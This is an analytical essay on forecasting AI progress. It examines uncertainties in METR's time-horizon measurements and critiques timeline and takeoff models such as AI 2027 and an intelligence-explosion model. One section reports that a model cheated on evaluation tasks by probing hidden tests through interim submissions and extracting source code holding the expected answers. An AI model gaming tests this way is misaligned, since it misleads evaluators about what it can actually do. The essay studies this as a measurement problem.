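Long tasks are expensive to create and to test on people, so METR has few of them. *How to game the METR plot* notes that in 2025 the range from one to four hours contained just 14 tasks. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when the measure first appeared, a horizon of 59 minutes, although the model succeeded at almost 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours. It failed all the tasks that take two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

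METR has since added tasks but still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, March 2026). Its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. If horizons double every four months, an interval that wide makes a forecast date uncertain by four months in each direction.

A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on all the tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes on those that METR keeps private. Nearly all the difference came from a few public tasks about optimising AI programs, a kind of work Opus 4.6 seems unusually good at. The model could also have done better on the public tasks if it had seen them in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had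 memorised the main ones.

The shortage of long tasks gets worse as AI systems improve, because no task in this set takes people more than 30 hours. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

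### Errors in the human times

Two equally qualified people can take very different amounts of time to do the same task. METR estimates that about 80% of individual attempts take between a third of the task's true length and three times that length. If nobody completes a task, a researcher estimates how long it should take, and about 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

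Some tasks rank among the longest because somebody overestimated how long they take, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than they look, and these errors don't simply cancel out. To measure the effect, METR added more random error to the human times, recorded how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to what they would be without any error. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7.6. But the method is very uncertain, and for the best models METR can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

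Another flaw makes the horizons too low. METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts, although the people who failed would probably have needed longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took the failures into account and got horizons 28% to 47% higher.

The choice of human testers also matters. METR's testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises them as a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. Unusually able testers would finish quickly, making the horizons too short for a comparison with ordinary programmers. But they also start each task unfamiliar with the project, which slows them down. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone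 who works on the code every day might need much less time.

If all the human times are too long by the same factor, so are all the horizons, but the doubling time stays correct, as it would for Ebola cases if health workers always missed the same share. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people changes the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't test the case where METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers, which would make the error vary with task length and could change the doubling time as well.

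### Fitting the curve

Until March 2026, METR's calculation included a penalty that made all the curves slightly too shallow. Correcting this mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At a doubling time of four months, that moves a forecast date by less than six weeks.

METR then tried other reasonable curves, which made a larger difference. These curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. The original curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a system fails a few of them, the best fit becomes flatter. Because there are no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the long end of the curve, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

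METR changed every failure in Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The model's 50% horizon then fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

METR tested the curves by leaving out groups of similar tasks and predicting the results on them. The version that gave all AI systems the same steepness predicted best. Most of the alternatives give recent models shorter 50% horizons than the standard method does, though usually within its wide confidence intervals. The published horizon that a forecaster starts from is therefore probably somewhat too high for performance on these tasks.

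### Whether cheating counts

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it used its interim submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the results under two other rules.

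| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Head start at a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | 10.6 months |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | | Over 18 months |

A forecaster who discards attempts in which the model cheated, instead of counting them as failures, will expect AI to reach any later milestone nearly 11 months sooner. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting these attempts as failures can make the horizon too low. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do, because it only exploited a flaw in the test.

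METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, and based this judgment partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to assess one model, but forecasters who choose a starting value because it fits the trend can't also use it as evidence that the trend is continuing.

### Choosing a doubling time

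METR has published several doubling times based on models from different periods. The table shows how long a 16-hour horizon would take to reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. That requires almost seven doublings.

| Doubling time | Models since | Time from 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2024 | 1.7 years |
| 131 days | 2023 | 2.5 years |
| 207 days | 2019 | 3.9 years |

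(METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives 196 days for the long period, which would make it 3.7 years.)

The choice between the first and last rows moves the date by more than two years. For a target this far away, that choice matters more than how GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is treated. For a nearer target, the starting value can matter as much as the growth rate. Going from 11.3 hours to 160 hours, about a month of work, takes 11 months at the fastest rate and 26 at the slowest. Starting from 71 hours, it takes 3 months at the fastest rate and 8 at the slowest.

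The recent models are more relevant to the next few years but provide less data than the long series, much of which comes from systems built by older methods. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reports that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, doubling every three and a half months. The note's writer, who was also a main author on the original paper, warns that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

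Part of the fast growth in AI time horizons may come from the scale used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time estimated partly from the period when AI systems crossed this easier range could make later growth look easier than it is.

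Even the fastest of METR's three rates may be out of date. METR spent 11 weeks studying AI research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's finding that the company's scores on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). If time horizons sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of 131 days would fall to about 69. The models behind the most recent gains are still unreleased, so a forecaster who starts from public models underestimates what Anthropic can already do.

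METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of this finding. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited by the technology writer Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Whether the faster rate will last depends partly on who is right, since a company can't increase its spending faster and faster forever.

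### Starting from outdated models

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon any AI would have at the end of the year. The survey gave the current value as 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3 to 3.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. (Naam gives it as 4 hours.) AI had already reached the lower end of the median forecasts almost eight months before the end of the year.

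The outdated starting value explains only part of this, because the panel also expected slower growth than METR's recent data suggested. It expected the horizon to grow by a factor of 2 to 2.3 in about eight months. The same growth from 3.1 hours would have given forecasts of roughly 6 to 7 hours. But a doubling time of four months would also have given 6 hours, even from the old value of 1.5 hours.

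Even people who work closely with the data can start from the wrong baseline. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a forecaster at METR, describes a prediction from early 2026 that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The prediction started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours. Within weeks METR had measured Opus 4.6, whose horizon was 12 hours even after the March correction, and the forecaster decided that 24 was too low. Applying the same growth factor to 12 hours would give about 58 hours.

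People who learn about AI from academic papers may be further behind. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that mention language models. They found 112,303 records, of which 18,574 evaluated such models. They then measured how far the tested models trailed the best model available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score.

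Across the 12,668 papers for which a gap could be calculated, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available, and that gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points behind the much more capable Claude Opus 4.5. According to Naam, about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has tested. By that rough conversion, the median paper tested a model with less than a quarter of the best available horizon.

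The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, but most papers don't give that date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. In the 746 papers that state a date and test a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, which would mean a horizon about 60% as long as the best model's. Researchers who report their test dates may also be more careful about choosing a model, so the smaller gap may not apply to the other papers. Both figures leave out the delay between the test and when someone reads the paper.

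Results from an old model would mislead less if readers knew they applied only to that model. But Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general. Many papers also omit the model's settings. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before they answer, only 21.2% disclose whether reasoning was turned on. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests with better models, so they can't tell how many conclusions would change. Some probably wouldn't. A hospital that plans to use a cheap model also has good reason to test that one.

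### Errors in the answer key

The test itself can also be faulty. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, the research institute behind the ECI, uses to compare AI systems. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

If every one of these errors caused Epoch to mark correct answers as wrong, a system able to solve 10% of the problems would score about 6%, and a perfect system would score 58%. Strong systems would lose more points than weak ones, which would have failed most of the faulty problems anyway. Progress would therefore seem to level off as AI came close to solving every problem. This example shows the largest distortion of this kind, because some errors may have had no effect on scores or made a problem easier.

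Correcting a test can introduce another error into forecasts. A forecaster who compares a new model's score on the corrected problems with an old model's score on the original ones will count some of the correction as progress. To avoid this, somebody has to retest the old models or re-mark their answers.

### When tests overstate practical ability

Most of METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, while real work often has neither. METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Its November update included tasks that call for more judgement. In one, AI systems had to design new evaluations for METR, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful.

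Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A forecaster relying on ECI scores could wrongly conclude that these models were ready for such work.

Some of the best evidence comes from AI companies' research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its AI agents complete real research tasks without help. METR's formula can convert these success rates into rough time horizons if two-to-four-hour tasks count as 2.8 hours and four-to-eight-hour tasks as 5.7 hours.

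| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

Even the October figure of 2.2 hours is far below the 16 hours at which METR's older tasks stop giving reliable results. At a four-month doubling time, the difference equals more than 11 months of progress. The growth rate also depends on the success rate used. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's recent trend, but the 80% horizon barely changed. Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% figures deserve less confidence because they lie well outside the range of the data.

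Naam concludes from results at the 80% success level that the famous charts are badly misleading. He estimates that AI completes tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google at that level. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, a gap of about five doublings, or some 20 months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

Much of this gap could come from a difference in units. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. If researchers at OpenAI and Google judge task lengths by their own speed, a job they call 16 minutes could take one of METR's testers more than two hours. Even a full factor of ten would leave the extrapolated horizons three to four times too long, so the difference in units probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Naam is also comparing real work with an extrapolation,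 because METR's published measurements don't cover the newest models.

No single starting value would suit every forecast, even within one company. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. A forecast of when AI will automate all of this research should give the most weight to the tasks AI does worst, because people will still have to do those tasks.

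## Tests of AI timeline and takeoff models

Forecasters need a model to turn a starting value into a date. A timeline model estimates when AI will reach some milestone, such as doing all the coding at an AI company. A takeoff model estimates how quickly AI will improve once it does much of the research itself. Outsiders have tested several of these models by changing an input, rerunning the code or comparing the forecast with later data.

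### Forecasts from computing power

*Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), the best-known early timeline model, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy used reference points from biology, which ranged from the computation a human brain performs while growing up (about 10²⁴ operations) to all the computation in the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors (about 10⁴¹). She then projected when a developer could afford the required computation, and got a median of about 2050.

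In a RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call the model extremely sensitive to its parameters, because modest changes to the biological estimates can shift the date by decades. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed about as often. Once developers stop raising their budgets, these trends together quadruple what they can afford every two and a half years, so an error of a factor of 100 in the required computation moves the date by about eight years.

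The forecast dates also depended on the assumed growth rates. Anson Ho and colleagues later estimated that better algorithms had halved the computation needed every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a factor of 100 in computation shifts a forecast by less than four years, and every forecast date moves earlier. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach with a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and his results depend mainly on how much of that research AI can take over. According to Sarma and colleagues, newer trend data move the central estimates of these models from about 2040 to about 2030.

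Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023), by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, drops the comparison with brains and estimates how much training a language model would need before a reader couldn't tell a long passage of its writing from a person's. Someone still has to choose the length of the passage. The errors that distinguish the model's writing from a person's become rarer only slowly as training grows, roughly with the 0.15 power of computation in a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. Making the passage ten times longer therefore multiplies the computation needed by about three million.

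Many newer models use trends that researchers can measure more directly, such as time horizons, staff numbers and the cost of running AI. Forecasters using these models don't have to guess how much computation a brain performs, but they still have to assume how each trend will continue.

### The AI 2027 model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the accompanying timeline model. The model forecasts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

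The simpler of the model's two versions extends METR's time horizon trend. The 80% time horizon starts at 15 minutes, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of work, and Lifland thought 10 years. In some simulation runs, every doubling takes equally long. In about as many, growth is superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

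The computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, pointed out that the superexponential version barely responds to the starting horizon. If the first doubling takes *T* months, the first *n* doublings take

*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.9²*T* + … + 0.9^(*n*−1)*T* = 10*T*(1 − 0.9^*n*).

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks toward zero, so all the doublings together take ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The table shows how long it takes to reach 256 hours, about a month and a half of work.

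| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Months if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 7.5 minutes | 11 | 50 | 31 |
| 0.9 milliseconds | 30 | 135 | 43 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 46 | 206 | 45 |

Lowering the model's starting value by a factor of a million delays the exponential forecast by seven and a half years, but the superexponential one by only 14 months. When a Reddit user reran the model's code with a starting value of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035 because many of the runs don't use the superexponential curve.

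The required horizon has little effect for the same reason. Lifland's requirement of ten years is about 80 times Jurkovic's month and a half, but reaching it takes only about eight more months. By contrast, if each doubling takes 5% less time than the last instead of 10% less, the time until the horizon becomes infinite rises from 45 months to 90. The original model fixed this reduction at 10% in every superexponential run.

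### Why a stable answer can be a warning

Analysts are usually pleased when an uncertain input has little effect on the result. The siege staff can stop arguing about whether there are 5,000 or 7,000 attackers, because even 7,000 can't inflict enough casualties in ten days.

The AI 2027 model's forecast barely changes with the starting time horizon because its formula makes the horizon infinite on a fixed date. That date depends on the first doubling time and the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. METR's measurements of what AI can do now have almost no influence on it, which a quick test with an absurd starting horizon, such as 15 nanoseconds, will show. A reader who sees the forecast plotted beside METR's data could easily think the data support it more than they do.

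The model's developers replied that the test should not have changed one input alone, because they think the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is. A much lower horizon today would put AI at an earlier, slower point on the same curve, so the current doubling time should be longer too. With the two inputs linked this way, starting from a horizon a million times lower adds about 27 years to the forecast instead of 14 months.

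The right test depends on why the starting value is wrong. If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected, so it makes sense to change only the start. If AI has made less progress than people think, the authors' version makes more sense. A factor-of-two error causes a delay of less than two months in one test and five in the other. Errors of a realistic size in the starting horizon therefore matter little either way, and the argument is mostly about the shape of the curve.

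The authors' main argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point be faster. They also think that planning and correcting mistakes are general skills, which make it easier to go from one-year tasks to two-year tasks than from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks. titotal doubts this, since there are far more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks than for long ones.

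Even if the argument about infinite horizons is right, it doesn't show when growth speeds up. Lifland guesses that the effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, but the formula applies it from the first doubling, at 15 minutes. He accepts that this is probably too aggressive for short horizons.

### The corrections

One test in the critique was a backcast, which runs a model backwards to see whether it reproduces the past. The model assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research and that the speedup would grow as AI improved. Run backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

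The authors found that the cause was a bug. The code raised the speed of research from 1.1 times normal to 8.5 times along a curve that passed through 3.1 at the halfway point. Lifland had meant the curve to apply only to the speed above normal, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5, and this gives a total speed of 1.9 times normal at the halfway point. Fixing the bug made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later.

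After the authors addressed all the bugs and improvements raised by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few they found themselves, the median date for a superhuman coder with Lifland's inputs moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors paid each critic $500. They argue that such revisions are normal in a young field, and that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. That may be true, but the errors were larger than many of the uncertainties that readers were debating.

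The model's second version, which the forecasters preferred, was supposed to start from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. titotal found that the code never used the curve fitted to the RE-Bench scores and instead used dates the forecasters had entered. The forecasters replied that their write-up had described these adjustments, but agreed that it wasn't clear enough. They also acknowledged that a graph they had circulated and compared with new METR results did not come from the model.

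Lifland's first revision, in June 2025, let the 10% reduction vary between runs. The group's next model, released that December, dropped RE-Bench but kept the superexponential formula, with each doubling typically taking 8% less time than the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the change from 10% to 8% would by itself push an infinite horizon from 45 months away to 56. The group also decided that it had originally given superexponential growth too little weight.

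### Several curves through the same points

In 2025, METR's data was not enough to determine which curve to use. To show this, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the measurements, without endorsing any of them.

| Assumption about growth | Horizon reaches 1.5 months | Horizon reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with faster research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
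| Exponential at the pace of 2024–25 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradually accelerating | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at the pace of 2019–25 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The AI 2027 authors liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

Later results have ruled out some of the possibilities. In May 2026, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That is far below the roughly 250 hours that the two fastest curves predicted for around that time. It is also about three times what the horizon would have been if it had grown from 15 minutes in early 2025 at the 2019–25 pace.

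The same measurement is weak evidence on whether growth is superexponential. Without the faster research, AI 2027's exponential curve gives about 1 hour 50 minutes for May 2026, 13 months after the forecast, and its superexponential curve gives about 2 hours 20 minutes. Both are too low, and the gap between them is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimates, even though the curves reach 256 hours more than a year apart.

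### The April 2026 update

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their forecasts for AI that can take over an AI company's coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update combined shorter doubling times, new data and a lower required horizon. It tests how much the forecasts depend on these inputs, but their separate effects are unclear because all three changed at once.

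The medians alone don't show the separate effects of the three changes, but arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much each could have contributed. With a four-month doubling time, halving the required horizon or doubling the current one brings the date forward by four months. The required horizon would have to fall by a factor of almost 20 to account for all of Kokotajlo's shift of about 17 months. In a superexponential model, it would have to fall even further, because the last doublings before the milestone are the shortest.

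A shorter doubling time affects every doubling. Measured from April 2026, Lifland's wait shrank from about 70 months to about 50, and cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 would be enough to explain that. Kokotajlo's wait shrank by about 40%, which would take a larger cut, so the other changes probably contributed more to his revision than to Lifland's. On this evidence, the shorter doubling times were the most likely main cause, at least for Lifland.

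Even with the code, nobody could divide the shift exactly among the inputs, because they interact. Cutting the required horizon to a quarter of its length saves 11 months if doublings take 5.5 months, but only 8 if they take 4, so the share credited to each change depends on which one the analyst makes first. Lifland also adjusts his models' results by judgement, which may account for some of the shift.

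When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. Within a year, both had moved their medians later by about a year and a half and then back again. This is the opposite of the assumption drag that Ascher found, since they changed their inputs quickly when the evidence changed. The revisions also show that a plan that would be sensible if the milestone arrived in 2028, but not in late 2029, needs more precision than these forecasts can provide.

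### A software-driven intelligence explosion

If AI can do AI research, better AI could produce still better AI, and progress could keep speeding up even with computing power and human staff held fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls this self-sustaining acceleration a software-driven intelligence explosion. The paper works out when it would happen and tests the answer against recent data.

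The model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. Doing a task better with the same computing power therefore counts as efficiency, even though most people would call it capability.

An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit research output. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, when AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited computing power can't raise output more than about sixfold. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, so AI supplies no more research labour than before. Meanwhile, each improvement takes more research than the last because new ideas get harder to find.

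The two conditions are

*g*ᵥ / *g*ᴿ > 1 and *k* × *s* × *g*ʰ / ((1 − σ) × *g*ᴿ) > 1.

Here *g*ᵥ is the growth rate of efficiency, *g*ᴿ that of research staff and *g*ʰ that of the time horizon. The software share *s* is the part of horizon growth that comes from better methods rather than more computing power. *k* describes how research work divides between short and long tasks, and σ measures how easily progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another. The efficiency condition means that each doubling of total research to date must at least double efficiency, or there won't be enough research labour to produce the next doubling.

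Tadepalli gave each input a range and a distribution, drew 200,000 combinations at random and counted how often both conditions held. The last column of the table gives each input's first-order Sobol index, the share of the uncertainty about an explosion that comes from that input alone. A growth rate of 0.69 means doubling in a year.

| Input | Central value | Range | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
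| Efficiency growth, *g*ᵥ | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
| Research staff growth, *g*ᴿ | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
| Spread of task lengths, *k* | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |
| Software share, *s* | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
| Time-horizon growth, *g*ʰ | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0% |

At the central values, the efficiency ratio is 1.07 and the capability ratio is 3.45, so both conditions hold. Both held in 49% of the simulation draws. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37%, only the capability condition failed in 7%, and both failed in the remaining 7%.

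The 49% depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, which is noisy and mostly historical, and Tadepalli stresses that it is not a probability of an explosion. The paper puts more weight on the finding that efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of draws, which depends only on which ratio is smaller, not on whether either exceeds 1.

Learning the true value of efficiency growth alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty, and learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency growth and the other inputs. Adding this to the 45% gives efficiency growth a total Sobol index of 76%, which strengthens the case for measuring it better.

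### How firm is the efficiency estimate?

The central efficiency ratio is only 1.07, so the conclusion reverses if efficiency growth is about 7% lower, at 0.86 instead of 0.92. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. The estimate closest to the input the model requires is 1.17, which gets half the weight and is based on the falling price of getting a fixed test score from publicly available models. The other three, each weighted one sixth, are 0.99 for training language models, 0.92 for image recognition, and 0.09 for language model improvements that work equally well at any scale.

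These weights are a judgement. If all four estimates counted equally, the average would be 0.79 and the ratio 0.92, so there would be no explosion at the central values. The share of draws that meet the efficiency condition would fall from 56% to roughly 42%. Relying only on the price-based estimate would raise the ratio to 1.36. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of weights, which isn't among the six inputs.

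The range of 0.42 to 2.02 also leaves out one of the four estimates, 0.09, because Tadepalli based the range's width on the uncertainty within each source and not on the disagreement between sources. The omission matters less than it seems, because the efficiency condition would still be met about 57% of the time if each draw used one of the four estimates, picked at random with the paper's own weights.

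The zero for time-horizon growth is partly due to its range, which covers only the statistical error in METR's trend since 2023. But even METR's slower trend since 2019, in which time horizons double every 196 days, would give a capability ratio of about 2.3. In this model, measuring time horizons more precisely would do little to settle whether an explosion happens. Time horizons may still matter a great deal for when AI reaches a given milestone.

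Two inputs to the capability estimate, *k* and σ, are uncertain. Tadepalli estimated *k* at 1.31 from 15 tasks that took people between four and 18.5 hours. Lowering the four-hour cutoff to one hour reduces *k* to 0.52. Nobody has estimated σ for this purpose, so its value comes from economic models of automation. Changing either input alone does not reverse the central result, but using the lowest values of both reduces the capability ratio to about 0.5.

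An explosion in this model can also be slow. At a ratio of 1.07, which counts as an explosion, doubling all the research done so far eventually raises the growth rate by only about 5%. The difference from a ratio of 0.99, which doesn't count as an explosion, would be hard to notice for a long time.

Tadepalli acknowledges that the model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power needed for their experiments, which could be a major bottleneck. The staff growth data cover the years since late 2022, while the price-based efficiency estimate covers only April 2024 to November 2025. In the model, AI never takes over all research, and AI with better research judgement than any person counts only as more efficient. Omitting computing power for experiments makes an explosion look easier than it may be, while the limited role for superhuman judgement may make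 it look harder.

### A curve that levels off

All these models assume that progress continues in some regular way. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) tested this assumption by fitting an S-shaped curve to METR's results for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. This curve looks exponential at first, grows fastest at its midpoint and then levels off. They found that the midpoint had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

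Ge and colleagues compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between curve and data. The error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. But the comparison is biased towards the S-curve, which they fitted by minimising errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised errors in its logarithm. On the first measure, a 10% error on GPT-5's two-hour horizon counts far more than a tenfold error on GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and both curves were judged on the same data used to fit them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge all these problems and say they wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast.

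Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the same month as the paper, and exceeded the limit implied by the S-curve. A curve of this kind reaches half its final height at the midpoint. GPT-5, released two months after the midpoint, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve should level off at no more than about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Even if errors in the human times reduced that by 60%, the most METR considers possible, it would still be slightly above the limit.

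Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which a system's horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for its ability to reason through a problem before answering. The first curve reached its midpoint in November 2024, and they expected the second to reach its midpoint in June 2026. They proved that multiplying several S-curves, each starting after the last, can produce what looks like steady exponential growth until the final curve levels off.

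This second model predicted about the same horizons as METR's original exponential until July 2026. Continuing the original seven-month doubling from early 2025 gives a horizon of about five hours by then, so both predictions were too low. But the idea behind the model could still be right. If past growth came from a series of separate breakthroughs, extending the trend means assuming that another will arrive on time, which the trend itself can't show.

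It is very hard to tell from early data where an S-curve will level off. When titotal fitted one to the RE-Bench scores, the result implied that AI had already almost reached its maximum. AI 2027 had avoided this by choosing its own maximum, well above the best human score. A forecaster who expects progress to level off needs evidence about the cause, such as a shortage of data or money, because the curve so far could continue in too many different ways.

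### Who checks the models

Sarma and colleagues report that neither Cotra's model nor Davidson's has had systematic independent replication or adversarial stress-testing. They recommend that independent institutions replicate and stress-test influential AI forecasts, as is common in climate modelling, and compare predictions with outcomes as evidence comes in.

Language models drafted most of the RAND report, as its opening pages disclose, while human researchers directed the work, checked facts and revised the text. This doesn't make its findings wrong, but the claim about replication needs some caution, because only a thorough search can establish that something hasn't been done. Informal checks do exist. People have rerun Davidson's model with newer data, and the critique of AI 2027 examined the code in detail. Both depended on volunteers taking an interest, so a less famous model could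 easily go unchecked.

Sarma and colleagues also find it encouraging that expert surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models have all moved toward earlier dates. They call these methods independent and say the agreement strengthens the signal. It probably strengthens it less than they suggest, because survey respondents and market traders read the same METR charts and follow the same product launches as the modellers.

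Published code makes a model much easier to check, as the corrections to the AI 2027 model show. Tadepalli has also published code, along with the four efficiency estimates and their weights.

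## Starting assumptions in AI risk forecasts and AI tabletop exercises

To estimate how much harm people will cause with an AI system, forecasters need to know what the system can do, the risk without AI, the number of people capable of an attack, how much AI helps them, and how well safeguards work. Most of the last four are harder to measure than a test score.

### A small risk model

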